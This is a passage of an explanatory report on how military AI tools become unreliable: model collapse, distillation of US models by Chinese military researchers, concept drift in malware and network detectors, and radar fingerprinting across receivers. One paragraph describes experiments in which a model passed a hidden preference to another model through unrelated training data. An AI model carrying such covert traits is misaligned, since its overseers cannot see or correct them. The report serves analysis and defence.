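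Removing suspicious text can also remove useful information. In another small test, researchers hid eight invented facts in a contaminated collection and deleted the most suspicious parts first. Deleting up to 60 percent made no difference, because the contamination had not harmed the model's learning. Deleting 75 percent removed some of the facts, and the model's recall fell from eight facts to six in one version of the test and from seven to five in the other. The full check would also take roughly five to ten months per billion tokens (word fragments) on a single processor core, although a two-stage version cuts the work by about 62 percent.

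The method covers only English text, so network logs and radar pulses would need other checks. Marking a record as machine-generated when a system creates it is far easier than determining its origin years later.

### Whether armed forces train this way

*Defense AI Models at Risk of Collapse According to Chinese Researchers*, a May 2026 article from Meta-Defense, suggests that model collapse has already reached military AI. It describes warnings that collapse could make strategic assessments less accurate and mislead commanders in combat. This danger is plausible, but the article is poor evidence that anyone has found collapse in a Chinese military system. It names no Chinese researcher, institution or paper, so readers cannot check who gave the warning or what evidence they had. It cites work on collapse by Bertrand and colleagues and the *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, but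 neither is about military systems. It also dates to "last weekend" an Apple study that came out in June 2025 and is about reasoning models failing on very hard puzzles, not collapse.

An opinion article published a month earlier, C4ISRNET's *Inside China artificial intelligence is a snake eating its own tail* (2026), argues that censorship makes the problem worse in China by corrupting the data that AI systems learn from. But censorship and collapse are different problems. Censored writing is a biased sample even if people wrote all of it, and adding more would not correct the bias. The two could reinforce each other if models trained on censored text then produced the data for later models.

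Better evidence exists about a related practice, distillation, in which developers train a model, usually a smaller one, on the output of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, supplied much of the material. Its fellow Sunny Cheung had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases.

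Some examples involve ordinary analytical work. Researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army, which deals with military intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted an AI model to process sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training examples for a tool that classifies social media posts. Other papers describe shrinking image-recognition models so they can run on drones and other equipment with limited computing power.

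A loop begins only if a new model's output is used to train its successor, and that model's output to train the next, which doesn't happen in any of these examples. A single round of distillation can lose rare cases, but the loss compounds only if the process is repeated. In the illustration with the 20 percent loss, a rare class would retain 80 percent of its share after one round and about 11 percent after ten. The developer can also test the new model against real examples and add whatever is missing.

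The more immediate danger of distillation is that the new model copies the old one's mistakes. If GPT-3.5's summary of a program omitted a security check, the domestic model would learn from that incomplete summary. OpenAI could hardly answer for that, since it didn't build the military tool or know what it was for. But the researchers who chose the summaries could have compared a sample of them with the original code. Anthropic says that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards.

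A new model can pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which a model with a preference for owls generated data unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on that data acquired the preference. Removing unsuitable examples did not prevent this, but the preference did not transfer when the two models came from different base models. A Chinese model trained on GPT-3.5's answers would therefore probably not inherit traits in this way. An armed force that distils one version of its own model into the next should take the risk more seriously.

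Several rounds of training on model output can also build up across organisations. In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Moonshot had already denied a US government claim that it built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. The advisory concerns companies, but Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that China's military and defence industry have very likely adapted both foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work. If a military laboratory distils a company's model that was itself distilled from an American one, the result is two rounds removed from the original. The laboratory's developers may not know this, particularly if the company routed its requests through proxies and did not disclose the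 distillation.

Nobody has publicly documented model collapse in a fielded military tool, in China or elsewhere. The papers that Reuters reviewed mostly describe research. In one of those closest to field use, researchers tested a model on tactical hardware during simulated operations. Training on artificial data does not always create a self-training loop. For example, simulated radar signals do not create one if engineers built the simulator from physics and measurements.

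The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, because armed forces rarely publish their software failures. Collapse would also be hard to recognise from the outside, because a tool that has lost the ability to detect a rare kind of intrusion misses it in the same way as one that was never trained to detect it or one whose data is out of date. Distinguishing between these causes would require the training history.

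### Who could measure the risk

The developer is best placed to measure the risk because it knows, or can record, how much synthetic data went into each version, and it can keep the original real data for comparison. Xie and Hu list several warning signs a developer can monitor: the most common words become even more probable, the number of distinct phrases falls, and accuracy on rare subjects drops early. They recommend setting limits in advance and returning to an earlier version when a model crosses them.

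Testing on rare cases requires enough of them to tell a real difference between versions from chance. Suppose one version of the network-defence tool catches 90 percent of the unusual intrusions and the next catches 72 percent. On ten test cases, the scores would typically be nine and seven, a gap that could easily be chance. On 100 cases, 90 against 72 would be hard to dismiss. A network with ten real intrusions a day, of which 1 percent use the unusual method, would take almost three years to supply 100 examples. The armed force may therefore have to pool cases from many bases or stage them in exercises. If the examples are secret, it will also have to run the test itself or give the developer cleared access.

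An integrator usually cannot inspect a supplier's training data, but it can compare the outputs of successive versions of a model. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how similar those outputs are. The method converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places the lists side by side in a table, M. It then multiplies M by its transpose (M with rows and columns swapped) and takes the logarithm of the determinant of the result. The determinant shrinks towards zero when the outputs become too similar, so a steady fall across versions is a warning. The integrator needs only a sample of outputs, and the precision of the measure depends mainly on the sample's size.

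This method would suit the changing line-up of language models on Maven. However, it measures how varied the output is without checking whether it is true, so the scattered output in the experiment by Khelifa and colleagues might look healthy. A tool that only answers "intrusion" or "normal" also has too little variety to measure. The method should therefore supplement the tests on rare cases.

The data owner can label which records came from a model and which a person checked against independent evidence. Labeling takes little effort if the system does it automatically, and without it neither the developer nor an investigator can easily calculate the share of real data. But the data owner has little reason to do it unless someone asks, because the benefit goes to whoever trains the next version.

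Operators can measure almost none of this, because the model produces no alert for a kind of intrusion it no longer recognizes. Commanders are no better able to detect the loss, but before approving a new version they can ask the developer how it compared with the old one on rare real cases. The developer can answer only if it kept such cases.

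## Cyber defence tools and data that goes out of date

A cyber defence tool can become unreliable even if nobody trains it on its own output. Attackers change their methods and the network changes too, while the model keeps using patterns from older data. The evidence for this is much better than for model collapse in military tools, because researchers have large collections of malware (malicious software) labelled by date and can test old models on newer files.

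### What the tools recommend

Cyber defence tools mainly advise on which alerts to investigate, which files or activity are malicious, and which machines to isolate. The US Army has described several of its own. Its *Speed as a weapon* covers NimbusAI, which works on the Army's main platform for network data. Analysts used to search this data for threats themselves. Now the software identifies threats and the analysts decide how to respond. An officer on the project says this lets one analyst do the work of many. Analysts also spend less time on traffic the software did not flag, which is where any intrusion it missed would be.

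Another tool, Panoptic Junction, works out where a system is most vulnerable and directs monitoring software to those places. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), an official Army article, reports that the prototype detected malicious activity with an 87 percent success rate, but gives no rate of false alarms. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop that any missed detections were either unsuccessful attacks or behaviour that could count as benign. This is only partly reassuring, because the tool still missed those unsuccessful attacks, and if the other behaviour was benign, the test had labelled it wrongly.

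Project Griffin is meant to act on threats as well as advise on them. IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the Army's August 2026 request for software that separates real threats from false positives, then isolates machines or blocks traffic automatically. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the software would respond together with a human operator or "perhaps in the future, even autonomously", according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). The software must let administrators set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds for some responses, stop pending actions and undo completed ones. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October for the $2.6 million pilot. The integrator would otherwise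 choose the balance between false alarms and missed attacks, but if Army administrators set the thresholds, the Army shares responsibility for it.

The Army also builds AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for work inside its own network. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them, and the command plans to loosen the limits on them gradually, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The Army is therefore developer, operator and commander, so there may be no vendor to blame. By loosening the limits, the command also assumes that the agents will keep performing as well as they have, but attacks may change after an agent has been given more freedom.

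Other headquarters are also adopting AI. US Cyber Command, which directs military cyber operations, asked for $138 million for one AI programme in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). NATO operators built and deployed their own agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

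### Flaws in the benchmarks

Developers often compare intrusion detectors on benchmarks, which are shared data sets with a label for every example. In the late 1990s, MIT Lincoln Laboratory built an influential benchmark for the Pentagon's research agency by simulating the traffic of an air force base. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan showed in 2003 that some of the attacks could be identified from a counter that every internet packet carries, which falls by one at each router. The values 126 and 253 appeared only in attack traffic, while most normal traffic had 127 or 254. A model could score well by learning this quirk of the simulation, but that would not help it detect attacks on a real base.

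Newer benchmarks have had similar problems. In 2021, Gints Engelen and colleagues re-examined CICIDS2017, a widely used set of simulated network traffic, and found errors in how its creators had generated and labelled it. They had to reconstruct or relabel more than 20 percent of the records. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) mentions a malware collection in which the word "Spotify" appeared in 3 percent of samples, all of them malicious. A model trained on that collection could learn to treat the music app's name as a sign of an attack.

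If developers shuffle several years of examples before dividing them into training and test sets, the model learns from attacks that came after some of those in the test. A tool in use cannot learn from future attacks. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that such tests inflate the results. A commander who sees a high benchmark score should therefore ask whether the test used only data from after the training period.

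### Labels from other detectors

Experts cannot examine every file, so developers often take labels from existing detectors. A common source is VirusTotal, which scans a file with dozens of antivirus products. Saul and colleagues confidently describe one file as benign because no product on VirusTotal had flagged it and it had a valid digital signature and a registered copyright. That judgement is reasonable for one file but risky as a general rule. Research they cite found that malware developers submit early versions to public detection tools and revise them until no tool flags them. A file with no warnings may therefore be malware that the attacker tested well.

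As with distillation, a model trained on labels from older detectors copies their mistakes. If the developer also tests the model against those detectors' labels, the copied mistakes will count as correct. Using the model's own predictions as labels adds the risks of recursive training.

### How fast malware detectors decay

Saul and colleagues tested how a malware classifier's performance declines as its training data ages. They used 50,090 malicious and 40,803 benign files from BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs that records when each one first appeared. They trained a standard classifier on files that appeared up to September 2019, used October's files to adjust its settings, and measured its performance each month until September 2020. The classifier used only static features, such as file size and byte patterns, which can be read without running the file.

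The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91. This score combines the share of malware that a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect tool scores 1. Most of the decline came late. Among malware families (groups of related programs) that were already in the training data, the classifier missed 3.6 percent of files in October 2019 and less than 5 percent in June 2020, but 11 percent in July and 15 percent in September. In September it also missed 27 percent of files from new families.

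The score fell entirely because the classifier missed more malware. False alarms did not increase, so analysts using the classifier would have had no extra alerts to make them suspicious.

When Saul and colleagues added correct labels for a random 1 percent of the previous month's files and retrained every month, the average F1 score rose from 0.966 to 0.978. In this collection, 1 percent is about 66 files a month. A vendor with access to new malware would struggle to argue that labelling so few files was too expensive, although secret military files would need analysts with security clearance.

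They also limited decay without retraining. They ran each file in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and had a language model write detection rules based on what the malware did. An attacker can change a file's bytes by adding useless code, but inventing a new way for malware to survive a restart takes more work. Their system, Trident, combines these rules with the static classifier and the language model's own classification by majority vote. Its F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and end of the year.

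The rules fail when malware crashes or detects the sandbox and hides its behaviour. The language model was newer than the BODMAS files, so it might have seen some of them in training. To check for this, the team wrote new rules from 2026 malware and tested them on 589 other files from that year. The new rules caught 93.9 percent, close to the 94.2 percent the earlier rules caught in BODMAS.

Network traffic is harder to handle because normal activity changes along with the attacks. A model can be wrong even if the traffic looks much as it did before, as with the midnight logins that turn out to be a new night shift. Michel and colleagues searched UGR16, a collection of internet traffic, for features that would last longer. Some of their features describe which machines connect to which, because an attacker who scans a network has to contact many machines whatever software they use. On the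 researchers' own measure of how well detection holds up, ordinary traffic features scored 0.38 in the last test period and the more stable set scored 0.60. Even the better set lost a good deal of performance, so choosing durable features delays the need for retraining but does not remove it.

### Why nobody can measure accuracy live

To calculate a tool's accuracy, someone must know which events were malicious. Analysts can investigate the alerts, but a missed intrusion produces no alert. It may be discovered months later, when somebody finds stolen files or an unknown account, or never. If the vendor calculates accuracy from the investigated alerts alone, a tool that misses every new kind of attack can still appear highly accurate.

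This delay limits the most common way of detecting drift, which is to watch for a rise in the model's errors. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) points out that these methods need the true labels immediately, while malware researchers usually get them much later. Michel and colleagues add that an alarm based on a detector's performance is no more reliable than the detector itself. Developers therefore often monitor the incoming data instead, where they can see a change before anyone knows the correct labels.

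### How a drift detector works

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested a detector of this kind on 23,190 malicious Android programs, dated from 2005 to 2020. It works as follows:

1. Sort the programs by date and divide them into batches of 50.
2. Train a one-class support vector machine on the first batch. This model draws a boundary around the typical programs and needs no labels.
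3. Divide the number of programs outside the boundary by the number inside it.
4. Apply the same boundary to the next batch and calculate the ratio again.
5. If the ratio has changed by more than a chosen threshold, retrain the malware classifier and draw a new boundary from the new batch. Otherwise, keep both.
6. Repeat with the following batch.

Suppose five programs in the first batch fall outside the boundary and 45 fall inside, a ratio of 0.11. In the next batch, 15 fall outside and 35 inside, a ratio of 0.43. The ratio has risen by 0.32, so the developer would retrain if the threshold were 0.2.

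The researchers compared three ways of maintaining a small neural network. Its average accuracy over the whole period was 82.5 percent without retraining and 96.7 percent with retraining on every batch. When they retrained only after the detector found drift, accuracy was 94.9 percent and they avoided about 65 percent of the retraining.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a military network. The classifier only had to distinguish one malware family from another, not malware from safe software. The researchers also adjusted its settings on the test data, because they had too few samples for a separate set, and they describe the results as an upper bound. A developer can use the detector without labels to decide when to retrain, but retraining requires labels, so someone still has to find out which new files are malicious.

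Monitoring the incoming data can also raise false alarms and miss real problems. New equipment on a base could change the ratio without making the classifier any worse, while activity whose meaning has changed, like the midnight logins, might not change the ratio at all. A slow shift could also stay below the threshold at every step. Michel and colleagues' stability measure guards against this by including the total change since the start.

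Kalný and colleagues compared the rules that a classifier learned in successive periods, which lets an analyst read what changed. No method was best for every pair of malware families, and their most reliable setting used two-month periods. A monitor based on that setting could therefore take weeks to show any sign of a fast-moving fault.

### A worked example of false alarms

An imagined network has 1,000,000 events a day, of which ten are malicious. When the vendor delivers the tool, it catches 99 percent of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The table shows an average day at delivery, after only the detection rate has fallen, and after drift has made both rates worse.

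| | At delivery | Detection falls | Both rates worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Malicious events caught | 9.9 | 8 | 8 |
| Malicious events missed | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | about 1% | about 0.8% | about 0.16% |

Even at delivery, only about one alert in a hundred is real, because harmless events are so much more common than malicious ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the same tool would be right in 99.9 percent of its alerts. Overall accuracy is just as misleading, because a tool that never raised an alert would classify about 99.999 percent of this network's events correctly. A detection rate such as Panoptic Junction's 87 percent is therefore of little use for estimating an analyst's workload without the false-alarm rate.

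After both rates worsen, only about one alert in 626 is real. If each alert takes three minutes to check, the daily work rises from about 50 hours to 250, or from six analysts on eight-hour shifts to 31. A base that cannot find the extra analysts will probably check fewer alerts or raise the alert threshold, and either way it will miss more intrusions.

A fall in detection alone is much harder to notice, because the number of alerts drops only from about 1,010 a day to 1,008, which is within the normal daily variation. Yet the tool now misses two intrusions a day instead of one every ten days.

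### Who could have seen the decay, and when

The vendor of a malware tool could have noticed the problem first. New malware circulates publicly, so the vendor can test each delivered version on recent samples without seeing any military data. Monthly tests of the classifier in the BODMAS study would have shown the problem in July 2020, or somewhat later if the labels were slow to arrive. A yearly test each October would have missed it for about three months. The vendor of a network tool depends on the base's own traffic or its analysts' reports to notice a decline, but lacking them does not excuse promising that the tool would stay accurate.

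Operators would notice a fivefold rise in false alarms on the first day. They might attribute it to a software update, but they could still report it and ask whether other bases had the same problem. If the tool only began to miss more attacks, as in the BODMAS study, they would have nothing to report until someone discovered an intrusion by other means. Blaming them for the weeks or months before that discovery would be unfair, though investigators could reasonably ask what they did afterwards.

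A commander depends on test reports, and the date of a report matters as much as its score. A practical test is to stage known attacks on the network and count how many the tool catches. With 20 staged attacks, a tool that still detects 99 percent would miss two or more only about 2 percent of the time, while one that had fallen to 80 percent would miss two or more about 93 percent of the time. A commander could order this test every few months and read the result without understanding the model. The test covers only methods the testers know, so a good result would not rule out a weakness against new ones. But if the last report was a year old and nobody had asked for another, the commander would have little basis for saying that the tool's decline could not have been detected.

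## Electronic warfare tools and signals that differ from training

Unlike vendors of malware detectors, vendors of electronic warfare tools can rarely test an old model on new real examples. Armed forces keep their radar signals secret, and an enemy may save some for wartime. Developers therefore train on simulations or on signals from whatever transmitters they can get, so the first real test of a tool may come in combat.

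### From radar pulses to a recommendation

An aircraft's warning receiver picks up pulses from many transmitters at once. Software first sorts the mixed stream by transmitter, using measurements such as frequency, the length of each pulse and the time between pulses. It can then give the crew three kinds of advice:

- which emitter (transmitter) the signal comes from, either by type or as an individual unit;
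- whether it is a threat, for instance because a radar has stopped searching and begun to track the aircraft;
- which stored response fits, such as a turn away or a jamming signal that engineers prepared in advance.

Vendors now offer AI for much of this work. Booz Allen's *AI-Powered Signal Processing Accelerates Next-Gen Electronic Warfare and Cyber Defense* says Army platforms must identify signals, interpret their intent and assign countermeasures, which requires constantly developing new detectors. DeepSig, another vendor, says its software recognises hundreds of signal types and also detects unknown ones.

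The first answer matters most because the other two depend on it. If a tool labels a merchant ship's navigation radar as a missile battery's, it will report a threat and recommend a response suited to a missile battery, even if the rest of the software works correctly. The crew loses some time if it turns away and may kill civilians if it fires.

### How a signal library is built and updated

Many systems identify a signal by looking it up. US combat aircraft carry mission data files, which Weichel, in *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force's EMSO wing*, calls "complex digital libraries that allow aircraft to identify and counter threats". A simplified entry might list a range of frequencies, pulse lengths and pulse intervals, the name of the radar that uses them, and a response. If the enemy changes the pulse interval, the signal may match no entry, or it may match another radar's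 entry and be given the wrong name. A wrong name is worse than no match because the result looks normal to the crew.

The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, based in Florida, maintains these files for the US Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Sensors on the F-35 and other aircraft record signals in flight.
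2. After landing, units send the recordings to reprogramming centres in the United States.
3. Engineers look for anything that has changed.
4. They decide whether the change is significant enough for an update.
5. If it is, they rework the file and send it back to the aircraft.

The wing's commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, told the magazine in late 2024 that updates used to come "maybe annually or semi-annually". He wanted software to automate the third step but had not found any that convinced him, and his post lets him recommend tools but not buy them. If engineers miss a new signal because they have too many recordings to read, the officials who control purchases bear some of the responsibility. The wing has since tried out two technologies that can find discrepancies in mission data, according to *350th SWW assesses EW integration, data at Bamboo Eagle 25-1* (Smith, 2025).

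One squadron in the wing produces F-35 files for all the US services, and another unit on the same base serves allied air forces, so a wrong entry can mislead many crews. The entry is fairly easy to fix because a library is live data rather than training data.

### Update times and the evidence from Ukraine

During the Cold War, sending a signal to a laboratory and getting a fix back could take weeks or months. It now has to take days or even hours, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). Fenner's predecessor, Colonel Josh Koslov, set a target of three hours, which he once called a "moonshot". In June 2024 he said that more than half of the 70 systems his wing worked on met it (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). In September, Fenner still described updates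 in under three hours as a goal for the wing (DefenseScoop, 2024).

Fenner's three hours start when someone discovers the problem. Discovery may take much longer than the fix, so an armed force that reports only its update time may leave out most of the delay. Suppose an enemy changes a radar's signal every 14 days. If the armed force needs five days to notice and two more to distribute a new file, its library is wrong half the time. Cutting distribution to three hours reduces this to about 37 percent, and halving the time to notice as well reduces it to about 19 percent.

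The war in Ukraine shows why speed matters, but there is little public evidence on how fast signals change there. In *War Machine Learning*, Vasankari (2026) reports from a ten-day visit to the Kyiv region in July 2025 that electronic warfare was extremely important, because jamming the link between a drone and its pilot was the most cost-effective defence. Developers were concentrating on drones that navigate by camera and need no satellite signal. This suggests that jamming was common enough to change what companies build, but Vasankari does not say how often either side changed its signals. Fenner told Breaking Defense that cheap commercial equipment was being used in Ukraine to blunt more sophisticated systems. Such equipment makes a library harder to maintain, because a new radio can reach the battlefield without the years of testing during which intelligence agencies could record its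 signals.

RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* concludes that the US reprogramming system was not designed for the speed that current threats require. The report also examines technology that would let an aircraft reprogram itself in flight. According to Breaking Defense's *'All about time'* (2025), the US Army has a more modest project, an AI tool that would let deployed soldiers do some of the reprogramming. Both approaches would save time and move part of the checking away from the specialists who do it now.

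Faster updates also leave less time for testing. Vasankari points out that updating a model can invalidate the evidence that the old version was reliable. Adding a library entry leaves the others unchanged, but retraining can make a model stop recognising an old threat. Knapińska and Furdek (2026) explain this problem for attacks on fibre-optic networks in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*. An armed force that retrains a radar model within hours would need to test it on old signals as well as the new one.

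### Why wartime recordings are scarce

*Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that public data sets are rare because radar emitters are confidential. For similar reasons, the methods in *Deinterleaving RADAR emitters with optimal transport distances* (2023) were developed and tested entirely on simulated signals. Such tests can show that a method works in simulation, but not how the simulation differs from the real world.

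Intelligence agencies have real recordings that they do not publish, but even they cannot record a signal that the enemy has never transmitted. Armed forces keep some radar settings, known as war reserve modes, unused in peacetime so that opponents cannot prepare for them. *RadarML* (White, Hosford and Ritchie, 2026) explains that software in modern radars can also change the frequency, pulse length and other settings from one pulse to the next, which adds to the difficulty. White, Hosford and Ritchie have published about two million recorded pulses to help researchers compare methods. They transmitted all of them with their own laboratory equipment, so the collection contains real radio signals but no enemy ones.

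A recording is also of limited use without a reliable label. An aircraft may capture an unfamiliar pulse near a coast where several radars operate, and analysts must work out which one sent it. If they guess wrong, the incorrect label enters the library as fact.

### When a model learns the receiver or the day

Some tools try to recognise an individual transmitter, for example to tell whether a radar that appeared today is the one an aircraft detected yesterday. This is called specific emitter identification, or radio-frequency fingerprinting. It relies on small manufacturing differences, which slightly distort the signals of two radios built to the same design. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, describe what reaches the software as:

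x = g(h(f(s)))

Here s is the intended signal, f is the distortion from the transmitter, h is the effect of the path through the air, and g is the distortion from the receiver. The model gets only x. If all the recordings of one radar came from one receiver on a cold day, and all those of another radar came from a different receiver on a warm day, the model could tell them apart without learning anything about the radars. It would then score well in testing and fail when the armed force replaced a receiver.

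*BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a collection of recorded radar pulses that lets researchers test for this problem. White, Jones and colleagues bought 12 software-defined radios of the same model in one batch and had them transmit the pulses in a chamber that absorbs echoes. A four-channel receiver, fitted with different combinations of antennas and amplifiers, recorded the pulses in three sessions over two days. The second session repeated the first on the following day. Before recording the third, they left the radios transmitting on a 70 °C hot plate for about five minutes, because heat can change a transmitter's fingerprint.

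They report their first results as macro-F1 scores at different signal-to-noise ratios. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the 12 transmitters' F1 scores, so each transmitter counts equally. F1, also used above for the malware classifier, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of pulses labelled as a transmitter's that did come from it, and R is the share of its pulses that the model recognised. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the signal with that of the background noise on a logarithmic scale. At 25 decibels (dB) the signal is about 316 times as strong as the noise, at 10 dB it is ten times as strong, and at 0 dB they are equal.

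The best model scored above 0.98 at 25 dB. At 10 dB it scored 0.71 on plain pulses and 0.57 on pulses that sweep across a range of frequencies, and at 0 dB it did little better than guessing. A distant radar usually gives a weaker signal, so a vendor who quotes only the 25 dB score is describing performance in favourable conditions.

Even the score of 0.98 is weak evidence of how a working tool would perform, because the training and test pulses came from one receiver channel in one session. Each transmitter had a single four-second recording for each type of pulse, and the team split the pulses from that recording between training and testing. Anything peculiar to those four seconds could have raised the score. White and colleagues warn about this risk and leave tests across channels, days and temperatures to future work. The data for those tests is now public, so a vendor who relies on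 the collection has no reason to skip them.

A fingerprint may also identify a transmitter's model more than the individual transmitter. Han (2026), in *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, sorted 134 Wi-Fi devices into four hardware generations and trained a classifier to recognise the generation of devices it had never seen. The real generations scored higher than all 999 random groupings of the same sizes, though still not above zero on Han's strict measure of information. The result therefore shows only that related devices share some traits, and those traits might come from how the recordings were made. In a further test on 122 radios of one model, the signals contained at least 3.3 of the 6.9 bits of information needed to tell all the radios apart. But each radio was recorded in only one session, so Han could not separate the radio's own traits from those of its session.

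If a tool labels a signal "the same radar as yesterday" when it has recognised only the same model, an intelligence analyst may conclude that one battery has moved when there are two.

### Loss of accuracy across receivers and days

Pan and colleagues measured how well fingerprinting works on unfamiliar receivers. They used recordings of six Wi-Fi transmitters from four evenly spaced days in one month. They trained on the first day's signals from five receivers and tested on five other receivers. Guessing at random among the six transmitters would be right about 17 percent of the time.

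| Accuracy on new receivers | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 77.4% | 72.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Model designed to ignore the receiver | 80.8% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 76.0% |

The basic model lost 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy on later days. The improved model outperformed the basic model every day and scored highest on day 3, so accuracy did not fall steadily with time. The number of receivers used in training mattered more. In one first-day comparison, an ordinary model was right on new receivers 77.2 percent of the time when trained on five receivers and 59.5 percent when trained on two. All the recordings came from an indoor test site with fairly stable conditions, so a moving aircraft would probably face larger changes.

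The study has no matching test on the receivers used in training, so it does not show the full loss of accuracy from replacing one. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) cites earlier research in which a small change in a receiver's imperfections reduced accuracy by about 20 percent. A change of frequency can reduce accuracy even more. Han cites a 2022 study in which a model trained on one frequency channel did little better than chance on a distant one, and its accuracy recovered only when it was trained on several channels.

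A few new samples can help a model a great deal. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a model that adapted with four labelled and four unlabelled samples was 81.5 percent accurate on the same day and 81.3 percent accurate on another. With two or three labelled samples, its accuracy was 2.5 and 3.4 points lower. An armed force can collect such samples from friendly transmitters whenever it changes a receiver, but to label samples from an enemy's transmitters it needs independent evidence of who was transmitting.

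### From simulated radar to measured radar

Simulation can supply examples that nobody has recorded, but it simplifies the world. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of this simplification in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, a project funded by the French defence ministry. Their models recognise vehicles in radar images and do not identify transmitters, but moving from simulated to measured data poses a similar problem.

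They took ordinary 3D models of ten vehicle types from the internet and deliberately did not adjust them to match the real vehicles in the test. Two simulators then produced radar images of each vehicle from all sides. One searches the 3D model for shapes known to give strong reflections, while the other traces rays as they bounce between surfaces. Using the same training method each time, the team trained models only on simulated images and tested them on real images from an airborne radar:

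- Models trained on the first simulator's images were right 80.6 percent of the time.
- Models trained on the ray-tracing simulator's images were right 86.4 percent of the time.
- Models trained on both were right 87.9 percent of the time.

The choice of simulator alone made a difference of almost six points. The developer makes that choice, and an operator would never see it. The final models also mistook about a fifth of the images of T-72 tanks for the similar T-62. If the two count as one class, overall accuracy rises to 92.1 percent. The same tool could therefore be adequate for an analyst counting tanks but poor for one trying to identify a particular regiment's equipment.

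Tests can hide this gap if the simulation fits the test too closely. Camus and colleagues describe earlier work in which models reached almost 95 percent accuracy with simulated images that researchers had closely matched to the real vehicles. Accuracy fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable test. A commander reading a vendor's report should therefore ask whether the people who built the simulation had already seen the test data. Camus and colleagues repeated their own experiment on a second set of real measurements that they had never seen, and got similar results.

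In a follow-up, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, varied the ground beneath the vehicles, because radar waves bounce between the two. Ignoring this variation could lower accuracy by more than four points. They then simulated 30 versions of the ground for each image, 648,000 images in all, in under four hours on a single graphics card. Models trained on the full set were right 87 percent of the time. Since the simulation needs so little computing, a vendor can hardly claim that simulating more than one kind of terrain was too expensive.

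Training on simulated data can also work well for radio signals. Henneke and Kurth (2025), in *Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition*, trained models on 1,000 invented communication protocols, then tested them on 880 real signals of 18 types, mostly from drones and their controllers. The task was to tell whether two signals were of the same type. With false matches limited to one in 1,000, the best design found about 70 percent of the true matches on average, while the better of two conventional methods found 26 percent. However, the test only covered types of signal, and a simulator can hardly reproduce the tiny flaws of a particular enemy radar.

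The errors of a physics-based simulator come from its equations and 3D models, and they stay the same however many versions of the tool an engineer trains on its data. Training on simulated data is therefore different from the recursive self-training that can cause model collapse.

### Who could know that the tool was out of date

An outdated library and a badly trained model can give the crew the same wrong label, but different people could have discovered the cause.

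| What went wrong | Who could know first | How |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy modified a radar before the war | Intelligence body | Its own recordings and other sources |
| The enemy used a war reserve mode for the first time | Probably nobody beforehand, then the operator | A signal that matches nothing or behaves oddly |
| The model learned the receiver or recording session | Vendor | A test on receivers and days left out of training |
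| A new signal was recorded but never added to the library | Reprogramming unit | Recordings waiting for analysis |
| The aircraft flew with an old file | Operator's unit | The file's version and date |

An intelligence agency may withhold a new recording from the crews who need it because using it would reveal how the agency obtained it. This can be reasonable, but the agency then knows that crews are flying with an outdated library, and it should answer for accepting that risk.

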